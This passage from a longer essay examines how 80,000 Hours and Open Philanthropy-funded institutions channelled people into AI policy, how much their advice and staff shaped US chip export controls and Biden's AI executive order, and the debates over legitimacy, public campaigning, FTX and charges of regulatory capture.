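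Britain's legal power over AI grew far less. The developers' promises at Bletchley were voluntary. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, CLTR warned that September that ministers lacked the powers they would need to intervene in an AI crisis and were relying heavily on voluntary commitments.

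By late 2026 the government was again hoping to lead through diplomacy. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham was also to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but he indicated that international principles should come first. British officials would still depend largely on an American company's cooperation to stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

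## What became of the people who followed the advice?

Britain's AI Security Institute hired its best-known staff from AI companies, and the people with the most visible influence on American AI policy mostly had careers in security or research before 80,000 Hours recommended the field. People who entered the field because of the advice are harder to trace, because 80,000 Hours mostly counted career changes as a total across all causes and described only a few of the people.

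### Counting career changes

80,000 Hours rated 50 career changes at 10 points in 2017, including those of the five people it helped to move towards AI policy or strategy that year. From 2013 to the end of 2018, it recorded 1,986 changes rated at 1 point, 133 at 10 points, 20 at 100 points and one at 1,000 points, across all causes.

In its notes for 2018, 80,000 Hours said it typically gave 100 points when someone had become, for example, an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours' help. Ten points often meant roughly a 10% chance of reaching that level, and could go to someone in an entry-level policy job. A graduate who joined a congressional office in 2018 might therefore score 10 points immediately, years before anyone knew whether the career had worked out. In 2018, 80,000 Hours also lowered its ratings of seven earlier career changes and recorded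 four cases in which it thought it had made someone's career slightly worse.

In its review for 2020, 80,000 Hours reported with disappointment that it had probably produced fewer changes in 2018 or 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. Its leading explanation was that its audience had grown dramatically up to 2017, giving it a one-off supply of easily persuaded people. AI policy rose to the top of its list during the weaker years, but the totals cover every cause, so moves into AI policy may still have increased.

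80,000 Hours then adopted a simpler test. It counted people who had taken a different job or graduate course and who thought there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without its help. It found 188 such changes in its 2020 review. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the test. It considered 19 of those cases the most impressive and another 69 moderately impressive.

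The number of changes due to 80,000 Hours could be anywhere from about 80, if all 266 people had only just met the 30% threshold, to 266, if all of them were certain.

By the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours had tracked 604 changes. It guessed that the true number was nearer 2,000, because it heard about only a fraction of them. The 604 is much lower than the 2,140 it had counted four years earlier, presumably because the new test was stricter. If AI policy still accounted for a tenth of the changes, as it did in 2017, about 60 of the 604 people would have gone into it. The share probably rose as the advice put more weight on AI, but this is a guess.

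In its summary for 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) mainly published activity figures. Podcast listening had doubled since 2020 and clicks on job vacancies had tripled, which shows that demand for the advice grew but not what people did with it. After 2022, 80,000 Hours resumed sending employers lists of suitable candidates. It reported 491 searches and 24 known hires in which a search had made some difference, again across all causes (80,000 Hours, 2025).

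### Who gets the credit?

Under its original points system, 80,000 Hours tried to estimate how likely each person was to have changed careers anyway. It also asked how likely they were to have reached an equally good job later, in which case it had only saved them time. It said these adjustments could reduce the credit by 80% or more, or by 20% or less.

Adding up accurate estimates of each group's impact can give the wrong total. In an example from 80,000 Hours, Sally makes a career change worth 50 units of good. One group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour, and she needs both groups' help to make the change. Each group can truthfully say that all 50 units depended on its help, so together they claim 100. If either group's help would have been enough alone, neither gets any credit, because she would have changed careers without it. 80,000 Hours knew about the problem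 but had not found a better method.

Such overlaps must have been common in a small movement. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey, 61% of respondents had heard of effective altruism before they came across 80,000 Hours, and 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans. The sample was also not random, because 80,000 Hours emailed people it had advised, and its managers wrote personally to people they believed their programmes had helped.

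80,000 Hours admitted in its 2019 review that it had been "overly credulous about how easy it is to cause career changes", according to its *Our mistakes* page. It also said it had not investigated such claims sceptically or thoroughly enough.

The individual stories are more convincing than the totals. Cullen O'Keefe, a Harvard law student, had planned to donate a corporate lawyer's salary or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and then a job offer from GovAI. Both O'Keefe and 80,000 Hours thought he would have been quite unlikely to take this path otherwise. Michael Page, a lawyer who went on to advise OpenAI and then joined CSET, estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought him into AI policy two years sooner than he would have entered it otherwise.

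Caleb W, a New Zealand official, was committed to reducing existential risk before he asked for advice. He then took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown, and estimated a less than 50% chance that he would have been on that path anyway. 80,000 Hours probably had more effect on where he worked than on his choice of problem.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey offers a partial check, because 80,000 Hours did not run it. Respondents divided credit for their impact among a list of influences, and Open Philanthropy weighted their answers by how valuable it thought each person's career was. In the weighted results, 80,000 Hours ranked second. But Open Philanthropy was the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the question has the same weakness, since people find it hard to know what they would have done without a particular piece of advice.

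### A much larger field

The field these people joined grew from about 100 people in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, according to rough counts of governance, policy and advocacy staff at AI safety organisations. Technical work grew from about 300 people to 600 over the same period. 80,000 Hours' formula implies that, all else equal, an extra person in governance was worth three times as much as one in technical work in 2022, but only 1.2 times as much in 2025. Policy had been recommended partly because it was neglected, and by 2025 it had lost most of that advantage.

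About 40% of the governance staff in the 2025 count worked at organisations founded since 2023. The largest was the European Union's AI Office, with roughly 50 people. Some of the jobs were also new types of work. In 2023, 80,000 Hours knew of few openings for outside evaluators of AI models, a field the Alignment Research Center then led. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the center's evaluation team, had about 30 staff by 2025.

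These counts could be too high or too low. They include people at broad research institutes who spend only part of their time on advanced AI, but they leave out RAND, Horizon's fellows, and everyone in Congress or an ordinary government department, where 80,000 Hours had told most of its American readers to go.

### From the institutes into power

The careers of some better-known people are a matter of public record:

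| Person | Earlier base | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | IARPA, then CSET | Biden White House, then president of RAND |
| Tarun Chhabra | Obama White House, then CSET | National Security Council, then Anthropic |
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown and CSET | White House adviser on AI, then Johns Hopkins University |
| Saif Khan | CSET | National Security Council, then Commerce Department |
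| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy, then CSET | OpenAI's board, alongside her job at CSET |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic |
| Jade Leung | GovAI | OpenAI, then Britain's AI institute |
| Cullen O'Keefe | GovAI | OpenAI, then LawAI |

Of the eight, only O'Keefe appears among the examples in 80,000 Hours' review of 2018. Matheny had already run a research agency, Chhabra had served in a previous administration, and Buchanan was an established scholar of cyber conflict. CSET gave them colleagues and time to study AI, but they did not need to be persuaded to work on policy. Their careers are therefore better evidence for funding institutions than for advising graduates.

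Perhaps the most dramatic decision came in November 2023, when Toner and three other directors of OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within a week, and Toner lost her board seat. 80,000 Hours had hoped that thoughtful people would be involved in such decisions. Here they were involved and had the formal power to act, but they could not make the decision last without the support of employees and investors.

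### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department required companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or the tools for making advanced chips. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips.

CSET researchers had proposed part of this more than two years earlier. In an April 2020 paper for Brookings, Khan and Carrick Flynn pointed out that China could not build advanced chip factories without equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If those countries withheld it, China would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies. Flynn had urged people in government in 2017 not to promote their best guesses, so by 2020 he had evidently become more confident, at least about chips.

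By October 2022 Khan was working on technology at the National Security Council, where Chhabra was the senior director for the subject. Matheny had left the White House for RAND three months earlier. The public record shows that CSET published a similar idea and that two of its former staff then worked in the office that coordinated such policies. The claim that the research changed the decision is an inference.

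The inference is plausible for the equipment controls, since officials had to know which machines China could not replace, and CSET had mapped the supply chain in detail. It is weaker for the chip ban, because Khan and Flynn had wanted China to remain a customer so that democracies could cut off particular users if necessary. The 2022 rule instead stopped sales of the best chips to the whole country.

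Many others were pushing in the same direction. The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines from reaching China, and in 2020 it cut the telecoms company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The National Security Commission on AI recommended joint controls on equipment with the Netherlands and Japan in March 2021. Republicans in Congress wanted tougher rules, and in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

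Some new controls would probably have come without CSET. CSET may have brought them sooner or improved their design, which could still matter a lot, because a badly chosen threshold lets a chip designer sell a slightly altered product. Nvidia did this within months, and the government had to tighten the rule a year later. It is also unclear whether the controls reduced the risks from AI.

### The executive order of October 2023

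President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The part closest to longtermist concerns used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. No known model had used that many. Developers had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

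Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI at the time, and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, coordinated the work. That December, Politico reported that RAND, by then under Matheny, had helped with the drafting, and that several provisions, including the reporting requirements, closely resembled its researchers' recommendations. So there is more direct evidence of involvement here than for the chip controls, though the provisions could resemble RAND's advice because several groups wanted the same thing.

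The reporting rules also resemble Muehlhauser's 12 ideas from that April, but they are much weaker. Companies had to tell the government about a frontier model but did not need a licence to build one. His ideas came from other people, so the resemblance can't show where officials got theirs.

Most of the order dealt with subjects other than extreme risks, such as discrimination, workers' rights, privacy, skilled immigration and the government's own use of AI. Civil rights groups and unions had campaigned on several of these. Seven AI companies had already promised the White House in July to have their models tested before release, and Altman had asked the Senate in May to license the most powerful ones. Reed told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to Biden's concerns. With ChatGPT in the news all year, an order of some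 kind was very likely. People from RAND and CSET probably had most influence on the sections about extreme risks.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting requirements after less than 15 months. The Commerce Department's institute for testing AI models survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. 80,000 Hours says the center's work includes tests for misuse and loss of control.

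The chip controls lasted better. Trump rolled back the broadest of Biden's restrictions in 2025 and put more emphasis on helping American AI companies, but 80,000 Hours in 2026 still considered chip export controls central to American policy on China and AI.

### Did it pay to be early?

The officials in these two episodes had entered the field before ChatGPT, and none of them was a beginner. A graduate who took 80,000 Hours' advice in January 2019 would have had less than four years' experience when the chip controls came out. The policy window opened too early for most people who had started in junior roles, though some may have contributed to either policy in ways that left no public record.

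Some latecomers rose quickly. Dean Ball started his newsletter on AI policy in January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and by the spring of 2025 he was in the White House helping to write the new administration's plan for AI. He had worked at think tanks for years and his views suited the administration, which helped him more than an early start on AI would have.

Later entrants have faced more competition, but they have also had more jobs to apply for. The number of vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 5,498, while clicks on them rose more than sixfold. Vacancies averaged about 175 clicks each in 2024, up from about 81 in 2020. Getting advice also became harder. According to 80,000 Hours' figures, there was one advising call for every three applications in 2020 and one for every seven in 2024. These figures cover all causes, and people may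 click on a job without applying.

Early and later entrants are hard to compare fairly, because the well-known early entrants are those who succeeded and most later entrants have had little time to do so. Being early probably helped people to run organisations and supervise newcomers, since the field had few experienced people. There is much less evidence that it helped junior officials to influence the first big decisions.

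For political appointees, the change of administration mattered more than when they had entered the field. Biden's appointees left in January 2025, regardless of their knowledge of AI. Chhabra went to Anthropic and Buchanan to a university. 80,000 Hours notes that many people move to contractors such as RAND when their party is out of power, so their expertise is not lost, but they can no longer make decisions.

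Credentials also lost some of their value. According to 80,000 Hours, 41% of middle-ranking and senior White House staff under Biden had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in Trump's first term. The early guides had emphasized top graduate schools, which may have prepared readers better for Democratic administrations than for Republican ones.

### Which jobs does 80,000 Hours recommend now?

Niel Bowerman, who made the numerical case for government careers in 2019, became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024. A year later, the organisation decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well. It published its guide to American policy jobs in November 2025.

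In 2019 its main argument was that government needed many more people who understood AI. It now puts more emphasis on how much jobs differ. The November 2025 guide advises readers to start with the risk that worries them most, find the policies that could reduce it, and then look for the offices that control those policies. For example, someone worried about AI systems escaping control might want safety tests before release, and so look for work on testing standards in the Commerce Department.

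The White House has only about 2,000 staff, and 80,000 Hours picks out five of its offices: the White House Office, the budget office, the National Security Council, the science office and the vice president's office. In Congress, it generally prefers the Senate to the House, committees to personal offices, and the majority party to the minority, though it admits that one influential member can outweigh a committee. The later career review says that appropriations committees matter more for AI than people often realise.

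The biggest addition is state government. In 2017 Brundage treated most state and local jobs as a step towards something better. 80,000 Hours now lists California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington as the most promising states. New York followed California with its own law on advanced AI in January 2026. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal to discourage new state AI laws, but that December Trump issued an executive order meant to weaken such laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. How much influence a state job offers over AI therefore depends partly on what the federal government will allow.

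Much of the older advice still holds, including that beginners should look for skills and contacts before a job title with "AI" in it. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours suggested offering to help with other people's projects and choosing work that leads to publications or policy memos. It added that technical expertise matters more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs.

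The 2026 career review also gives a better reason to work on implementation than the size of the federal budget per official. Congress passed major laws on opioid addiction in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising until 2022, largely because of illegally made fentanyl. An AI law could become outdated in the same way, so it helps to have people in government who notice when this happens and can change the rules.

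The recent advice on defence is inconsistent. The November 2025 guide lists the Defense Department among the especially promising places to work, but the 2026 review expresses reservations about sending people there.

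## Was it legitimate for one movement and its funder to build this career path?

By the autumn of 2023, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's money had helped pay for the advice that sent people into AI policy, the institutes that trained them and some of their salaries in Washington. Paying the salaries was legal because a 1970 act lets non-profits pay people who work in federal offices. Critics asked whether a small movement should have so much influence over how a government understands a technology, especially when some of the movement's members had close ties to AI companies.

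### The Politico investigation

Brendan Bordelon made this case in Politico on 13 October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, each of whom had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and two congressional committees important to AI rules.

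Bordelon also documented ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, Holden Karnofsky was married to its president, and Jason Matheny had just joined the trust that helps oversee it. Matheny's think tank, RAND, had received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. In April Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a detailed licensing plan to members of another philanthropic network, saying he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the email's recipients to keep the plan off the public internet, which RAND said was because it wasn't final.

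The article implied that the network would focus Congress on speculative dangers and steer it towards licences that protected OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Bordelon inferred this and gave no example of a fellow changing a bill to suit a donor. One of the three senators said his fellow had little to do with AI.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the funder had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows and that money did not motivate its work. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

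The reply about screening is only partly convincing. In 2021 Open Philanthropy listed alignment with its longtermist priorities among its three main selection criteria. A document from August 2022 still said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said the fellowship valued ideological diversity. Horizon may well have dropped the criterion later. Zwetsloot did not tell Bordelon what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The next month he told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refused donors who wanted specific policy outcomes, and the magazine named two other foundations among Horizon's supporters.

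Lazzaro (2023) overstated the case in Fortune by describing the network's influence as covert. Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, and 80,000 Hours had been publishing its career plan for years. But people in the field did tend to keep policy ideas private. Alstott's email and Rethink Priorities' restricted survey of policy goals are two examples. They often had a good reason, since they feared promoting a harmful idea, but keeping quiet made them look as if they had something to hide.

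### How unusual was this in Washington?

Bordelon supplied much of the evidence that outside funding was normal. That December, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six new AI fellows in Senate offices. AAAS ran the scheme, and the companies provided about 35% of the money. A former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI had suggested the scheme to the head of AAAS over dinner. AAAS also placed more than 270 other scientists and engineers across the government that year, with most of the funding coming from the government, science foundations and non-profits.

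Companies have other ways to reach congressional staff. Shaw (2026) described in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* how an industry non-profit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million between them. Those totals cover lobbying on every subject, but they are well above the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year as an independent non-profit.

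Party think tanks are another precedent. They supply many appointees, and few people in Washington think this is improper. Effective altruists could fairly say they were doing what conservatives, liberals and technology companies had long done.

The comparison is weaker on concentration of funding, because Open Philanthropy paid for fellows, think-tank research and career advice at the same time and for largely the same reason. A senator's office could ask its Horizon fellow, CSET and RAND about a bill and think it had three independent opinions, when the same donor was funding all three. CSET and RAND both said donors had no influence over their conclusions, but a donor can shape a debate by choosing which researchers to fund.

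Party think tanks also depend on elections, because their people leave office when voters reject the party, but voters have no such control over a foundation. The same is true of the foundations behind AAAS, though they were not mainly trying to get the government to take one unfamiliar danger seriously. Congressional staff can discount Google's advice because they know what Google wants, but in 2023 many of them probably did not know what longtermists wanted.

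David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, therefore called for full disclosure of where fellows came from. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, wanted to go further and bar fellows from working on any issue in which their funders had an interest. He criticised the company-funded fellows on the same grounds. But his rule would have stopped most AI fellows from doing the AI work that the offices wanted them for.

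TechCongress is stricter about its funding and applicants. It started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but later stopped taking corporate donations, and it is wary of applicants who want to work on only one technology. Its founder said that two-thirds of its fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. Zwetsloot and several critics agreed that the best solution was for Congress to hire its own experts. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and one researcher told Transformer that a replacement would cost nearly $100 million a year, about as much as Open Philanthropy had given CSET in total.

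### Whose concerns were missing?

Critics in AI ethics objected to the focus on extinction among the fellows and their allies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that it would distract lawmakers from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, expected Congress to make only one serious attempt at AI law before losing interest. If he was right, time spent on superintelligence would leave less time for those other problems.

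RAND replied that analysts could study both kinds of risk at once. Later events only partly support the critics. Most of Biden's executive order dealt with subjects other than extreme risks, so extreme risks had evidently not crowded them out. Neither side got a general AI law from Congress. But the critics were right about resources. Civil rights groups and the Algorithmic Justice League were only starting to organise together in Congress, and one critic in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the funding of AI policy staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

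Mittelsteadt (2023), of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, complained in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that officials left AI policy to technologists. Of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee, 22 were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. A task force made up almost entirely of technical experts designed a public computing service for researchers who could not afford their own, but only two paragraphs of its 104-page report established that the problem existed. Mittelsteadt thought that an economist would have checked whether it existed first, and that in most cases the cost of computing was not a serious barrier.

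Mittelsteadt was not writing about effective altruists, and the complaint only partly fits them, since GovAI had political scientists and 80,000 Hours also recommended law and economics. People in the movement had degrees in different fields but often held similar views about what mattered most, and hiring more economists who agreed with them would not have changed that.

Cremer and Kemp had already made this deeper criticism from inside the field. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two of the institutions where long-term AI policy began. *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. The 2024 version explained that this approach defines such a risk by the enormous future value that humanity might lose, rather than by extinction itself. The definition depends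 on utilitarian, longtermist and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not share. (Transhumanists want to use technology to surpass human limits.) Cremer and Kemp thought it undemocratic for a field with such unusual values to speak for humanity, especially when its views suited elites who were helping to create the danger.

Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, whatever they think of utilitarianism, and that justifies working on the problem. But it doesn't settle how much to sacrifice for a small reduction in the risk. Someone who counts trillions of future lives might accept years of delay to medical advances that a sick person alive today would not. 80,000 Hours told readers that its ranking depended on such values, but voters whose senators took advice from Horizon fellows got no such notice.

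Cremer and Kemp's argument also has a drawback. If foundations needed public approval for what they fund, the public would probably neglect the same problems that governments do. Open Philanthropy funded work on advanced AI partly because governments neglected it. It seems reasonable to let donors pay for research on unpopular questions, and to require more openness once they pay for the people who help write laws.

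### Quiet work or public campaigning?

The early advice favoured preparation inside institutions over public campaigns, partly for fear of starting a race or provoking bad laws.

Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, challenged this caution in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on 22 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Grace (2022) wrote that people who feared extinction had treated slowing AI as almost taboo while spending years on extremely ambitious technical plans, and she wanted them to judge both by the same standard. She guessed that some attempts to slow AI were probably worthwhile, but mainly wanted people to think about it.

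One objection was that if careful developers slowed down, reckless ones would win. Grace answered with a simple game in which each of two sides decides whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs both sides 10 units. If there is no catastrophe, a side that built alone takes 10 units from the other. When the rival holds back, building is worth

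−1 + 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = −1,

compared with 0 for holding back too. When the rival builds, building is worth −6 and holding back −10. Each side should therefore copy the other, and they can avoid the race if each trusts the other to wait. The best choice changes with the chance of catastrophe:

| Chance of catastrophe | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
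| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages mean little. But the example shows that two people can agree on the rules of the game and still disagree about racing, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Grace also listed valuable technologies that societies had held back, including human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering. She thought the public would be easy to persuade, since strangers she talked to were often already worried. She responded to the fear of bad regulation by arguing that regulators need much less understanding to slow an industry down than to speed up a particular part of it, so clumsy rules might work well enough.

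That is the weakest part of her case, as one of her own examples shows. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is evidence that a government can hold back a technology for decades, but also that a bad rule can last that long. A clumsy AI rule might slow only the most careful companies, as Brundage and Muehlhauser had feared.

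Later campaigners went further than Grace. Holly Elmore, who wanted a pause in AI development, argued that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public advocacy for one because they could lose influence with AI companies. By 2026 Segerie was also calling for more advocacy. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) concluded that the movement was too close to the companies and that others should lead.

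Grace seems to have been right about the public. In a Politico poll reported in September 2026, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She had also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But in December their leaders were still asking for government limits, so agreement among executives had not been enough.

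Public campaigning and work inside government also depend on each other. Worried voters can make a senator want a bill, but someone in the senator's office has to know what to put in it. The early advisers had a fair case for staying quiet when they had nothing to propose. That case was much weaker after ChatGPT, when proposals existed and the public was already paying attention.

### The cost of FTX

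FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He had been the movement's best-known donor and Flynn's main backer. 80,000 Hours had presented him as a model of earning to give. Scribner (2026) wrote in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that his conviction damaged effective altruism's reputation.

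In the year after the scandal, the movement's people still helped with Biden's executive order and Britain's AI summit, and Horizon kept placing fellows. Over time, though, losing its other very large donor left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, just as journalists began to ask about concentrated influence. The scandal also gave opponents an easy line of attack. Bordelon introduced effective altruism to his readers as the movement Bankman-Fried had made famous. Almost three years later, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) still used him to attack Anthropic, in which FTX had invested.

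The fraud is a reason not to trust a small group to use money and influence quietly just because its members mean well, since many of them had trusted Bankman-Fried. It is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### "Regulatory capture"

Regulatory capture happens when companies get a regulator to serve their interests instead of the public's. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said harmed start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by defending the company's work with the government and its support for a national standard (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*,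 2025).

The attacks spread to effective altruism as a whole after the labs' announcement of September 2026. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Sacks included groups linked to the movement in what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described these attacks as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they led to laws, and noted that public worry seemed to have grown since the attacks began. Conservative outlets also criticized the movement's funding. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) covered Coefficient Giving's plans for AI, and *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged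 a premeditated campaign.

Critics on the left had different complaints. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that the movement gave Silicon Valley's elite a justification for oligarchy. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accused Sacks himself of self-interest, since he is a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments. His interests are a reason to check his claims, but they don't show that he is wrong.

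Whether regulation would help the leading companies depends on its design. Levine argued in 2023 that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. This was true of the reporting rule in Biden's order, because its threshold was so high. A licensing requirement would favour the established companies, because a start-up that wants to catch up must eventually get a licence and can afford fewer lawyers. Raji's warning and Sacks's charge apply most strongly to licensing.

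The charge of regulatory capture fits Amodei's later proposals less well. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that he wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and that Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. Such a wait would set the leader back most, since its rivals could use the time to catch up. But Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases, and a company with friends in government could use that power against competitors.

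The financial conflict has grown since 2023. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of AI safety funding depended on the stock market listings of two AI companies. If that money arrives, many of the people paid to criticise AI developers will depend on fortunes made from those companies. Moskovitz's promise to give away his returns addresses personal profit, but not the conflict facing a grantee whose budget falls when a law it supports lowers a company's share price.

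The movement's name had become a practical problem for people already in policy careers. By September 2026, an applicant to the Defense Department whose résumé listed an Open Philanthropy fellowship would have had to explain it.
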